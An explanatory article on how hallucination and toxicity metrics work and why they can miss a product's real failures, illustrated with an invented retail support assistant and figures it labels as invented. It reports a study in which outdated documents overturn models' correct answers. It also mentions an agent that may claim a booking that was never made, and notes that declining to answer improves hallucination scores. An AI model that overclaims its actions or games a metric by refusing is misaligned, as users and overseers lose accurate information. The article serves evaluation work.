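# Generic Hallucination and Toxicity Scores as Proxies for Product-Specific Failures

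## What the scores measure and what counts as a product failure

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a huge amount of writing how to continue a text, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Companies build products on these models, such as support assistants, search tools and programs that draft a doctor's notes. Once a product has thousands of users, its makers cannot read every conversation, but they still need to know how often it fails. Teams often use an off-the-shelf score (also called a generic metric), a ready-made measure that they apply unchanged, whatever the product is for. Common examples are scores for hallucination, roughly false or unsupported statements, and for toxicity, roughly hostile or abusive language.

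A team that uses a generic hallucination or toxicity score as a proxy monitors it in place of the rate of product-specific failures, which is harder to measure. These failures are outcomes that the product's users or experts in its field would judge wrong, given what the product is for. Whether the score rises and falls with that rate depends partly on what the score measures and partly on what can go wrong in the product.

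### The model is one part of the product

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar's *AI Evals*, which answers questions from the engineers and product managers they teach, lists the parts of a product as the model, the prompts, the retrieval, the tools and the application code. Prompts include the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives with each user's message. Retrieval, in full retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model before it answers. Tools are functions the model can call, for instance to look up an order. The application code connects these parts and provides the user interface. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, similarly treats testing an agent, a system that acts over several steps, as testing the model and the software around it together.

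The same model can do well in one product and badly in another. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) demonstrate this in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had reversed, then gave models a genuine but outdated document and counted how often it overturned an answer the model had got right unaided. For Llama and Qwen, two freely downloadable model families, the document alone overturned 30% and 37% of those answers. Adding an instruction to follow the document raised those figures to 66% and 75%. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5 failed on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without help.

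These are stress tests on questions that the researchers picked because the guidance had changed, so nobody should expect such rates from an ordinary product. In a two-option test, adding dates to the prompt made little difference, but when the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Whoever builds the product decides whether the model receives that information.

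Products also differ in what counts as wrong. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. They separate model-level evaluation, which tests a model's general abilities, from product-level evaluation, which covers the whole system in its context of use. Their examples include a tool that transcribes clinical conversations, where one error could reverse a diagnosis, and a platform that writes personalised maths stories for pupils, where the team has to balance engagement against sound teaching. An invented detail is a serious fault in the clinical record but may be what the story is meant to contain.

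### An invented example: a retailer's support assistant

The assistant described here is invented. A retailer puts it in a chat window on its website. Its instructions tell it to be polite, to answer from the company's help pages, and to pass the conversation to a member of staff when a customer asks for one. A search step fetches help pages before each reply, and the assistant has tools for looking up orders and starting refunds. It fails in five ways:

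- It repeats an outdated returns page correctly. The page still gives customers 60 days to return goods; the retailer cut the period to 30 and nobody took the page down.
- It does not hand over to a person when asked, and offers another help article instead.
- It looks up the wrong order, then gives an accurate delivery date for a parcel the customer was not asking about.
- It states something that no document supports, such as washing instructions for a jacket when the pages it has fetched cover only sizes and delivery.
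- It is dismissive to an upset customer without using a rude word: "As already explained, refunds take ten days. Is there anything else?"

The list is realistic. *AI Evals* uses the examples of a shopping bot that gives the wrong return policy and an agent that must pass the correct order number before it cancels anything. It also warns that many failures happen at handover, when the assistant transfers a customer too early, too late or without the necessary context. Anthropic's sample test for a refund conversation checks for empathy as well as a processed refund.

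A customer would call all five failures, but they need very different repairs. Somebody has to delete the old page, whereas the wrong order might come from the model, the tool or how the instructions describe the tool. Van der Maden and colleagues found that teams often have evidence that something is wrong but get stuck because they cannot tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model caused it.

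### Hallucination: faithfulness and factuality

The word "hallucination" is used for failures of at least two qualities. Faithfulness (also called groundedness or attribution) means that the source documents given to the model support the text. Factuality means that the text is true, whatever the documents say. A reply can have either quality without the other. When the assistant repeats an incorrect 60-day return period from its documents, its reply is faithful but false. When it tells a customer that the jacket can be machine-washed at 30 degrees, and the documents don't say so, its reply is unsupported even though the label inside the jacket confirms it.

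The split comes from research on summarising. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the original document, even if that part was true. In one of their examples, a model summarising an article about the London mayoral election correctly added the year, 2016, which the article did not mention. The human-written summary added it too. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions acceptable where they make a better summary, but noted that researchers had not agreed on this. More than 90% of the material their models brought in from outside the document was wrong, so lack of support was a fair warning of falsehood in news summaries written by the models of 2020. The same need not hold for a support assistant with an outdated help page.

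*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns faithfulness into a test that a person can apply. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to [the source], [the statement]" with whatever level of confidence the evaluator has chosen. For example, "According to the returns page, customers have 60 days" passes if that is the period given on the page. The paper deliberately excludes factuality and leaves source quality to another measure, which a team that adopts only the attribution test will not have.

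Later writers broadened "hallucination" to cover false statements of any kind, so its meaning depends on the reader's field. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has just read a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might call it correct.

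Liu and colleagues propose making the hidden assumption explicit. An evaluator fixes a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the real world) and a conflict policy *P*, which determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. Every claim in the model's output is then true, false or unknown relative to *W* and *P*, and the output hallucinates if and only if at least one claim is false. The 60-day reply contains a hallucination if the reference world is the retailer's current policy, but not if it is the returns page. The washing instructions are unknown relative to the help pages, so Liu and colleagues would not count them as a hallucination, while Maynez and colleagues would, because nothing in the documents supports them.

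*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as text that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and treats factuality as a separate problem. By this definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. If a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and a user asks where the document says they took place, the answer "Paris" is true but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. The paper adds that people often mistake TruthfulQA, a widely used set of test questions, for a test of hallucination when it measures factuality. Two hallucination scores can therefore disagree about the same reply without either being faulty, so a buyer has to find out what each one compares the reply against.

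### Toxicity: a definition that varies by tool

In practice, toxicity means the rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language that toxicity classifiers are trained to detect, though the exact definition varies between tools. The best-known definition comes from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that became the standard tool in research and closes at the end of 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition was made for comment sections, where the danger is that one participant drives out another.

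Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, find problems with both halves of that definition. The public wording requires both rudeness and driving people away, but the instructions for the people who labelled the training examples required only one, so the model learned something different from what its users were told. Evidence that toxicity drives people away is mixed at best. In one experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there. Perspective also scores a short text without taking into account the speaker, the person addressed or the conversation so far.

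Other tools define toxicity differently. DeepEval's *Toxicity*, the documentation of a score in a software library for testing language-model products, lists personal attacks, mockery, hate, dismissive statements and threats. Amazon Web Services' *Toxicity* describes an evaluation that also looks for sexual references, profanity and flirtation, so a flirtatious reply counts against a model there but falls outside DeepEval's list. It is harder to decide whether the invented assistant's brush-off, "As already explained", counts as toxic. DeepEval lists dismissiveness, but its example tells someone that their opinion is worthless and that they are wasting everyone's time. The brush-off is much milder, and only someone who knows that the customer is upset, and has perhaps asked twice already, would see much wrong with it.

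### From a score to a flag

DeepEval's toxicity score comes by default from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Perspective uses a classifier trained on labelled comments. Both give a score between 0 and 1, and a team that wants to act on it needs a threshold for flagging text. DeepEval's default threshold is 0.5, and higher scores are safer. Van der Maden and colleagues treat choosing the threshold as a separate decision from choosing what to measure, because the threshold sets how much failure the team will accept. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers who used Perspective often picked a threshold study by study and did not report why.

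Testing the flags requires comparing them with human judgements of the same conversations. Those judgements are based on the trace, the full record of one interaction with the product, including messages, retrieved documents, tool calls and replies. Even a trace may not show whether the product failed. Anthropic distinguishes the record from the outcome, and gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database may not hold a reservation.

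Two rates summarize the comparison. The true positive rate is the share of real failures that the score flags, and the true negative rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves unflagged. "Positive" here means that an error is present. In an example from *AI Evals*, reviewers identify 10 failures and the automatic check catches eight, a true positive rate of 80%. They also identify 100 good outputs and the check passes 95, a true negative rate of 95%, with five false alarms. A stricter threshold usually catches more failures but raises more false alarms. The ratio of false alarms to real catches also depends on prevalence, the real share of outputs that are failures, which is small in a product that mostly works.

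### Three questions about any score

In social science, a broad notion such as toxicity becomes a construct when somebody defines it exactly. An instrument, such as a classifier or an LLM judge, then produces numbers meant to capture the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the numbers that way. Hartmann and colleagues apply these terms to Perspective. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that work on reducing hallucination is futile until somebody has shown that the metrics capture it. The usual evidence is agreement with human labels, which is weaker than it looks if the labels and the tool share an origin. Hartmann and colleagues point out that when a test set follows the same labelling scheme as Perspective's training data, agreement shows only that the tool has learned the scheme.

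A score could measure faithfulness perfectly and still be of little use to a retailer whose main trouble is missed handovers. Husain and Shankar think ready-made scores usually have this problem. They advise teams not to use them as measures of quality, though teams may use them to find traces worth reading. They describe their advice as sharp opinion about what works in most cases, and they sell a course in the alternative, so it should be weighed as practitioners' testimony. To check whether it holds for a given product, a team needs a list of that product's failures. The team gets this list through error analysis, in which people read traces, note what went wrong, and group the notes into kinds of failure that they can count.

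A score may track failures while nobody is trying to improve it, then stop tracking them once a team does. Liu and colleagues ask what it means to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", and whether the gain would carry over to another setting. Bang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a better score means fewer failures. One way to reduce hallucination is to have the model decline to answer when it is uncertain, which prevents invented content but adds no knowledge. If the retailer's assistant declined every question about washing a jacket, its hallucination score would improve, but the customer still wouldn't know whether the jacket was machine washable.

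## How off-the-shelf scores are computed

Developers compute hallucination scores in six main ways, which differ mostly in what they compare a reply with: an ideal answer, a source document, other replies from the same model, or a second model's opinion. Toxicity scores usually come from a classifier that rates the reply on its own. These details matter because two scores with the same name can differ for the same reply.

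### Word and meaning overlap

The oldest method measures how closely a reply resembles a reference, which is a good answer written in advance. Lin's *ROUGE* introduced the best-known version in 2004 for grading summaries, when a large human evaluation could take more than 3,000 hours.

ROUGE-N counts the sequences of *n* words that the reply shares with the reference and divides by the number of such sequences in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share only the two-word sequence "the gunman" with the reference, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. The first gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.75 and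 the second gets 0.5, which is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

A support assistant's answer can get a high ROUGE-L score and still mislead the customer. Suppose the retailer's reference answer is "You can return goods within 30 days of delivery" and the assistant writes 60 instead of 30. Eight of the nine words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 8/9, or 0.89.

In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) compare meanings instead of exact words. They point out that when the reference is "people like foreign cars", older overlap measures score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model, BERT, to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence. It then pairs each token in the reference and the reply with the most similar token in the other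 text. Recall, *R*, is the average similarity over the reference's tokens, and precision, *P*, is the average over the reply's tokens. The score usually reported combines the two as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version. They averaged the scores of a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences to get a baseline *b*, then converted each raw score to (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50, so anyone comparing two published BERTScores needs to know whether each is raw or rescaled.

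Anyone using these scores assumes that a correct answer will resemble the reference and a wrong one won't. Somebody also has to write the references. In *QuIM-RAG*, Saha, Saha and Malik (2025) prepared questions and answers by hand so they could use BERTScore on an assistant for a university's website. Some variants avoid that work by measuring overlap with the source document instead. Kulkarni and colleagues include one, Knowledge-BERTScore, among the metrics they test.

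### Testing each claim against a document

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates three probabilities: that the first supports the second, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. If the first text is the source document and the second is the reply, the probability of support can serve as a faithfulness score. But these classifiers are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, and they do badly on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a classifier assigned a 0.91 probability of support to a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no basis in the document.

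The method splits both texts into sentences and tests every pair. For each summary sentence, it keeps the highest probability that any document sentence supports it, then averages those values. In the example, the values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The unsupported sentence is now easy to spot in the separate values. The average is less reliable because it depends on the length of the summary. Ten more sentences at 0.98 would bring it back up to 0.91.

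Laban and colleagues also built a second version that uses a small trained layer to weigh all the values for a sentence, because otherwise a single chance match can make an unsupported sentence look consistent. Both versions count added information as an inconsistency if the document doesn't support it, even if it is true, as Maynez and colleagues did.

Newer classifiers accept longer passages, but many still have a length limit. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) describes the usual workaround, in which the software splits the document into chunks of whole sentences, tests the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score. If that score reaches the threshold, normally 0.5, the claim counts as supported.

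Scoring a claim against each chunk separately works as long as one chunk contains all the evidence. Suppose the second page of a retailer's terms gives sale items the same returns period as full-price goods, and the ninth page sets that period at 30 days. The claim "You have 30 days to return a sale jacket" follows only from the two pages together. If they are in different chunks, every chunk gets a low score and the software flags a correct claim. Godbole and Jia ran the same classifier with and without chunking on documents of more than 500 words, and it labelled claims as supported 6% less often on average with chunking.

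Some scores use questions to compare the reply with the source. Q², another of the metrics in Kulkarni and colleagues' test, generates questions from the reply, looks for the answers in the source and checks whether they match the reply. Laban and colleagues describe others that generate the questions from the document, which makes them sensitive to what a summary leaves out. Most faithfulness scores check only what the reply contains, so they don't penalize omissions.

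### Splitting the reply into claims

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduces a set of scores for products that answer from retrieved documents. Its faithfulness score uses two prompts to a language model. The first asks the model to break each sentence of the reply into one or more short statements. The second provides the retrieved text and asks whether it supports each statement, with the model explaining briefly before answering yes or no. The score is the fraction of statements that the model judges to be supported.

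Say a customer asks the retailer's assistant how to return a jacket, and the reply makes five claims:

1. Customers have 60 days to return goods.
2. They need the order number.
3. The refund goes to the original card.
4. Refunds take ten days.
5. Return postage is free.

The returns page supports the first four claims and does not mention postage, so faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. The 60-day claim gets full credit even though it is false, because the outdated page supports it. The invented promise of free postage lowers the score by 0.2, the same as an invented detail about the colour of the returns label would. In a reply with 20 claims, it would lower the score by only 0.05. Godbole and Jia apply a stricter rule, under which a whole response passes only if every claim passes, so this reply would fail.

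Scores with the same name can test different things. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that the faithfulness score in DeepEval, the testing library from the previous section, penalises only claims that contradict the documents. Nothing on the returns page contradicts free postage, so by that rule the same reply would get 1.0 instead of 0.8. The study's question-answering system scored between 0.893 and 0.902 when it had retrieved documents. It scored 0.978 without any documents, because there was nothing to contradict.

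The study recommends reading faithfulness together with answer relevance, which measures whether the reply addresses the question but, by design, not whether it is true. In Ragas, a language model writes several questions that the reply would answer, and the score is their average similarity in meaning to the customer's actual question. This might catch cases where the assistant responds to a request for a human with another help article.

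### Asking the model again

Some scores need neither a reference nor a document. SelfCheckGPT, which Es and colleagues describe briefly, samples several answers to the same question and measures how well they agree. The assumption is that a model's answers stay much the same when they are factual and vary when they are made up. If an assistant recommends washing a jacket at 30 degrees, then at 40, then not at all, its advice is probably made up.

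Semantic entropy measures how much the answers disagree. The software samples a set of answers and groups them by meaning, putting two together if each entails the other, so "30 days" and "thirty days" fall into one group. In its simplest form, the method computes the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If six of ten answers give the returns period as 30 days, three as 60 and one as 14, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

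Computing the entropy requires generating ten answers where the customer needed one, then comparing them with each other. Entropy also can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a consistently correct answer. An assistant that retrieves the outdated returns page every time will say 60 days every time, and its entropy will be zero.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is the easiest scoring method to set up because it needs only a prompt. Es and colleagues compared Ragas with one. They gave the judge a definition of faithfulness, the context and the answer, and asked for a score from 0 to 10. Other judges give a rating out of 100 or five stars, choose the better of two answers, or classify a reply as hallucinated or not, as the GPT-4 judge did in Kulkarni and colleagues' test.

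Es and colleagues note that a language-model judge's scores depend on the wording of the prompt, and that when the judge compares two answers, their order can change the result. Judging overlaps with claim-splitting, since Ragas also relies on a language model's verdicts. Ragas uses many small verdicts instead of one large one, which brought the results closer to human judgements in Es and colleagues' own test.

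A judge can assess only what the developer puts in the prompt. If the prompt contains only the reply and the retrieved help pages, the judge can't detect that the assistant looked up the wrong order. It could in principle check for all five of the retailer's failures if the prompt included the whole trace, the retailer's current policies and a description of what the assistant is for. But a team that adds all this has written a test for its own product, so the score is no longer off-the-shelf.

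### Rates on a fixed set of questions

Published hallucination rates often measure how a model performs on a public set of questions, not how a product replies to its users. Testers put the same questions to every model, grade the answers and report an average or a percentage. TruthfulQA works this way, with several acceptable answers to each question. Kulkarni and colleagues compared 37 models using TruthfulQA and a set of conversations based on supplied documents.

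The grading can use any of the methods above, and the choice can reverse the result, so a leaderboard percentage means little unless the scorer is named. In Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison, Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. They scored low on Knowledge-BERTScore because a refusal has little in common with the source text. They scored higher with an entailment classifier and the GPT-4 judge because a refusal contains nothing invented.

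Leaderboards also rank the scorers. LLM-AggreFact, which Godbole and Jia re-examined, ranks automatic checkers by their average balanced accuracy across 11 collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's true positive and true negative rates. A team could use this ranking to choose a checker, but not to estimate how often its own product hallucinates. That estimate would require questions from the retailer's customers and answers from the assistant with its help pages and order tool attached.

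### Perspective API and Detoxify

Perspective API returns scores for toxicity and for attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, describes the toxicity score as a measure of similarity to comments that people had called toxic or likely to make someone leave a conversation. The "or" matches the looser labelling rule, not the published definition.

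The model behind the Perspective API score has changed. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes its replacement, a single multilingual model that works on characters instead of a fixed vocabulary. Jigsaw also tested the new model on deliberately disguised spellings.

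Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective processes only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. That is roughly 85 words of English. If a support reply opens politely and turns insulting in its third paragraph, Perspective could score only the polite opening.

Researchers also disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a balance that no real product has. Suppose the score is exactly right on the balanced set, so that 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only one in 100 of the retailer's replies is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even. The same score then means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

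Unitary's Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, and a team can run it on its own computers. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* lists a separate model for each of three public competitions that Jigsaw ran on toxic comments. Depending on the model, the output includes scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that models trained on Jigsaw's data inherit Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. An assistant might be marked down for quoting a cheerful customer's "damn good jacket", while the brush-off to an upset customer contains no profanity. Detoxify's makers say in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that the models are likely to fail on unfamiliar kinds of toxic language,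 and they encourage developers to train the models further on examples from their own use case.

### Guard models with a written policy

A guard model is a language model that classifies text as allowed or not allowed. Some guard models take the definition of what is not allowed from the prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models that classify a message, a reply or a whole chat using a policy the developer includes in the prompt. The retailer could write a rule against dismissing an upset customer and submit the full conversation, giving the model the context that Perspective lacks.

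Hartmann and colleagues observe that guard models leave the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that developers track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions. Two teams using the same guard model may therefore be measuring different things under the name of toxicity. One team's measure may also change when somebody edits the policy. OpenAI's separate moderation service has 13 fixed categories instead, but its default model name always points to the latest model, so the model can change without the customer changing anything.

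### Summarising a whole model's toxicity

Classifiers such as Perspective score one text at a time. To compare models, Gehman and colleagues introduced two ways to summarize these scores that researchers still use. They took 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and used the first half of each as a prompt. A model then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scored them all.

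Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among the continuations of each prompt and averages those maxima over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Here is how they work on made-up scores, with three prompts and four continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
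|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.62 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.20, 0.31, 0.12, 0.44 | 0.44 | No |
| C | 0.03, 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.05 | No |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.44 + 0.05)/3, or 0.37. Toxicity probability is 1/3, or 0.33. But the 12 scores average only 0.17, and just one of them reaches 0.5.

Both summaries describe the worst of several attempts, and as *Aya Model* (2024) notes, both rise with the number of attempts. If each continuation independently had a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 0.50 for GPT-3 on non-toxic prompts, which a rate of about 2.7% per continuation would be enough to produce. The worst case is useful to a developer who wants to know what a model is capable of, but a customer of the retailer gets only one reply.

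The prompts are also half-sentences from web pages, which few people type into a support chat. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists several successors. One covers 28 languages, and another consists of 2,546 prompts filtered from a million real interactions with language models. The second is closer to what a product receives, but it is still not a sample of any particular product's traffic.

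### What the toolkits supply

Evaluation toolkits provide some of these calculations ready-made. One is Ragas, a software library that Es and colleagues connected to LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building products that retrieve documents. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists Ragas's four main metrics. Faithfulness and answer relevance apply to the reply. Context precision measures whether the search ranks the relevant passages higher, and context recall measures how much of the correct answer the retrieved passages cover, so someone has to supply that answer.

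DeepEval has its own faithfulness and toxicity metrics. It calculates toxicity as the number of toxic opinions in a reply divided by the total number of opinions, so lower is better, unlike with faithfulness. Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer* describes a tool that uses a small classifier called Celadon to rate each category of toxicity from 0 to 3, with user-adjustable thresholds.

Better engineering can reduce a score's errors, but some failures lie outside what it compares:

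| Family | What it compares the reply with | What it misses by design |
|---|---|---|
| Word and meaning overlap | A reference answer or the source text | Small changes that reverse the meaning; good answers unlike the reference |
| Entailment classifiers | Sentences or chunks of a document | Errors in the document; support spread over distant passages |
| Claim splitting | The retrieved documents | Errors in the documents; omissions; how much each claim matters |
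| Repeated samples | The model's other answers | Mistakes that the model makes every time |
| LLM judges | Whatever the prompt contains | Anything the prompt leaves out, such as the order record |
| Fixed question sets | The set's accepted answers or sources | The product's own documents, tools and users |
| Perspective and Detoxify | Patterns learned from labelled online comments | The rest of the conversation; for Perspective, text after 501 characters |
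| Guard models | A written policy | Bad behaviour that the policy does not cover |
| Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability | A toxicity scale, using the worst of several continuations | How often a single reply is toxic |

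## Why an accurate score can still miss a product's failures

A score that measures faithfulness well can still mislead a team if most of the product's failures have little to do with faithfulness. Psychologists and political scientists have worked on this kind of problem for decades because they also have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or democracy.

### From a loose concept to a number

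Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels of measurement. The first is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word such as "democracy". For a particular study, researchers narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that serves as the construct. They then choose an indicator, a procedure for scoring cases against that definition. The fourth level is the scores.

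Suppose an indicator gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency. One critic might object that the indicator misapplies the study's definition of democracy. Another might accept the scoring but object that the definition leaves out something essential. Adcock and Collier want to keep these objections separate, because better scoring cannot settle a dispute about the definition.

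A team that installs an off-the-shelf faithfulness score starts at the third level, because somebody else has already chosen the construct, support from the retrieved documents, without knowing what the product is for. The retailer wants to know how often its assistant lets customers down, and the score's accuracy doesn't show whether a lack of support from the documents is a good definition of those failures.

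Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument without first spelling out what the concept covers. Their example is text that demeans social groups. Somebody has to decide which groups to include and which signs to count, such as comparing people to animals. Members of those groups can help with this, for instance by pointing out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". They would find it much harder to spot the same gap in a finished classifier. Similarly, the retailer's support staff can argue about a written list of failures, but few of them could say what is wrong with a classifier.

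### No settled meaning of "hallucination"

The conflicting definitions of hallucination in the first section are typical of the field. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Venkit and colleagues audited 103 publications on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. Venkit and colleagues found that the meaning of "hallucination" had drifted and that researchers' definitions did not match what affected users experienced.

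Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, and 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

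When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods, the detection methods among them flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. Such a detector might flag the retailer's assistant for saying "I'm not sure whether that applies to sale items, so I'll pass you to a colleague", even though the retailer wants it to say this.

The human judgements that researchers use to test scores also vary. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination. Most compared the text with its source. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and in 11 it was unclear what the evaluators had used. Nearly half of the evaluations concerned summaries, where comparison with the input is standard practice. A score's agreement with labels based on such comparisons is evidence that it measures faithfulness to the source, but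 does not show whether the source was up to date.

### A thousand conversations

Suppose the retailer's staff read 1,000 of the assistant's conversations and judge that 100 of them failed, each in one way. They also run a faithfulness score and a toxicity score on the same conversations. These are invented results:

| Staff judgement | Conversations | Flagged by faithfulness score | Flagged by toxicity score |
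|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| No handover to a person | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong order | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupported statement | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Dismissive tone | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable | 900 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39 | 2 |

The faithfulness score is fairly good at detecting unsupported statements. It catches nine of the 12, a true positive rate of 75%, and leaves 958 of the other 988 conversations unflagged, a true negative rate of 97%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 86%. Measured against all 100 failures, the same flags have a true positive rate of 9% and a balanced accuracy of 53%, compared with 50% for flagging conversations at random.

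Nine of the 39 flagged conversations (23%) are real failures. That is more than twice the overall failure rate of 10%, so the flags help somewhat in choosing which conversations to read. But 91 of the 961 conversations that pass (9.5%) are also failures, so a conversation that passes is almost as likely to have failed as one picked at random.

The toxicity score flags two acceptable replies that quote a customer's insult, but none of the eight dismissive replies. A dashboard would show pass rates of 96.1% for faithfulness and 99.8% for toxicity, although the staff found only 90% of the conversations acceptable.

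Suppose the team spends a month on unsupported statements and halves them, from 12 to 6. It can truthfully report a 50% cut in hallucinations, but total failures have fallen only from 100 to 94. If all 40 policy failures came from one outdated returns page, deleting that page would have cut the total to 60.

### What counts as evidence of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of construct validity. Adcock and Collier, who counted 37 adjectives that later writers had attached to "validity", recommend treating the various checks as different kinds of evidence about one question, whether the scores mean what people take them to mean. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adds that the answer is always a matter of degree.

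Content validity is how fully a measure covers the important parts of a construct. Some measures of democracy once gave high scores to Central and South American countries where elected governments had little authority over the military. Adcock and Collier describe how scholars responded by adding to the definition of democracy that an elected government must have real power to rule. The retailer can check coverage by comparing its list of failures with the failures the score is designed to detect. The score covers only unsupported statements, which make up 12 of the retailer's 100 failures, so it has poor content validity as a measure of failure in general.

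Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. In the example, the faithfulness flags have a correlation of 0.40 with the staff's labels for unsupported statements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure that nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. Two scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending may agree because both count arrests instead of crimes. Similarly, two faithfulness scores that rely on the outdated returns page would both count the 60-day answer as faithful.

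Discriminant validity is the reverse check, that a measure doesn't track a different construct too closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, using results from 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. The paper notes that this might be because the benchmarks define the concept differently, not because any of them is faulty. But the accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. That score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

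Published benchmarks often come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Just over half of the articles presenting them offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most of the articles (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

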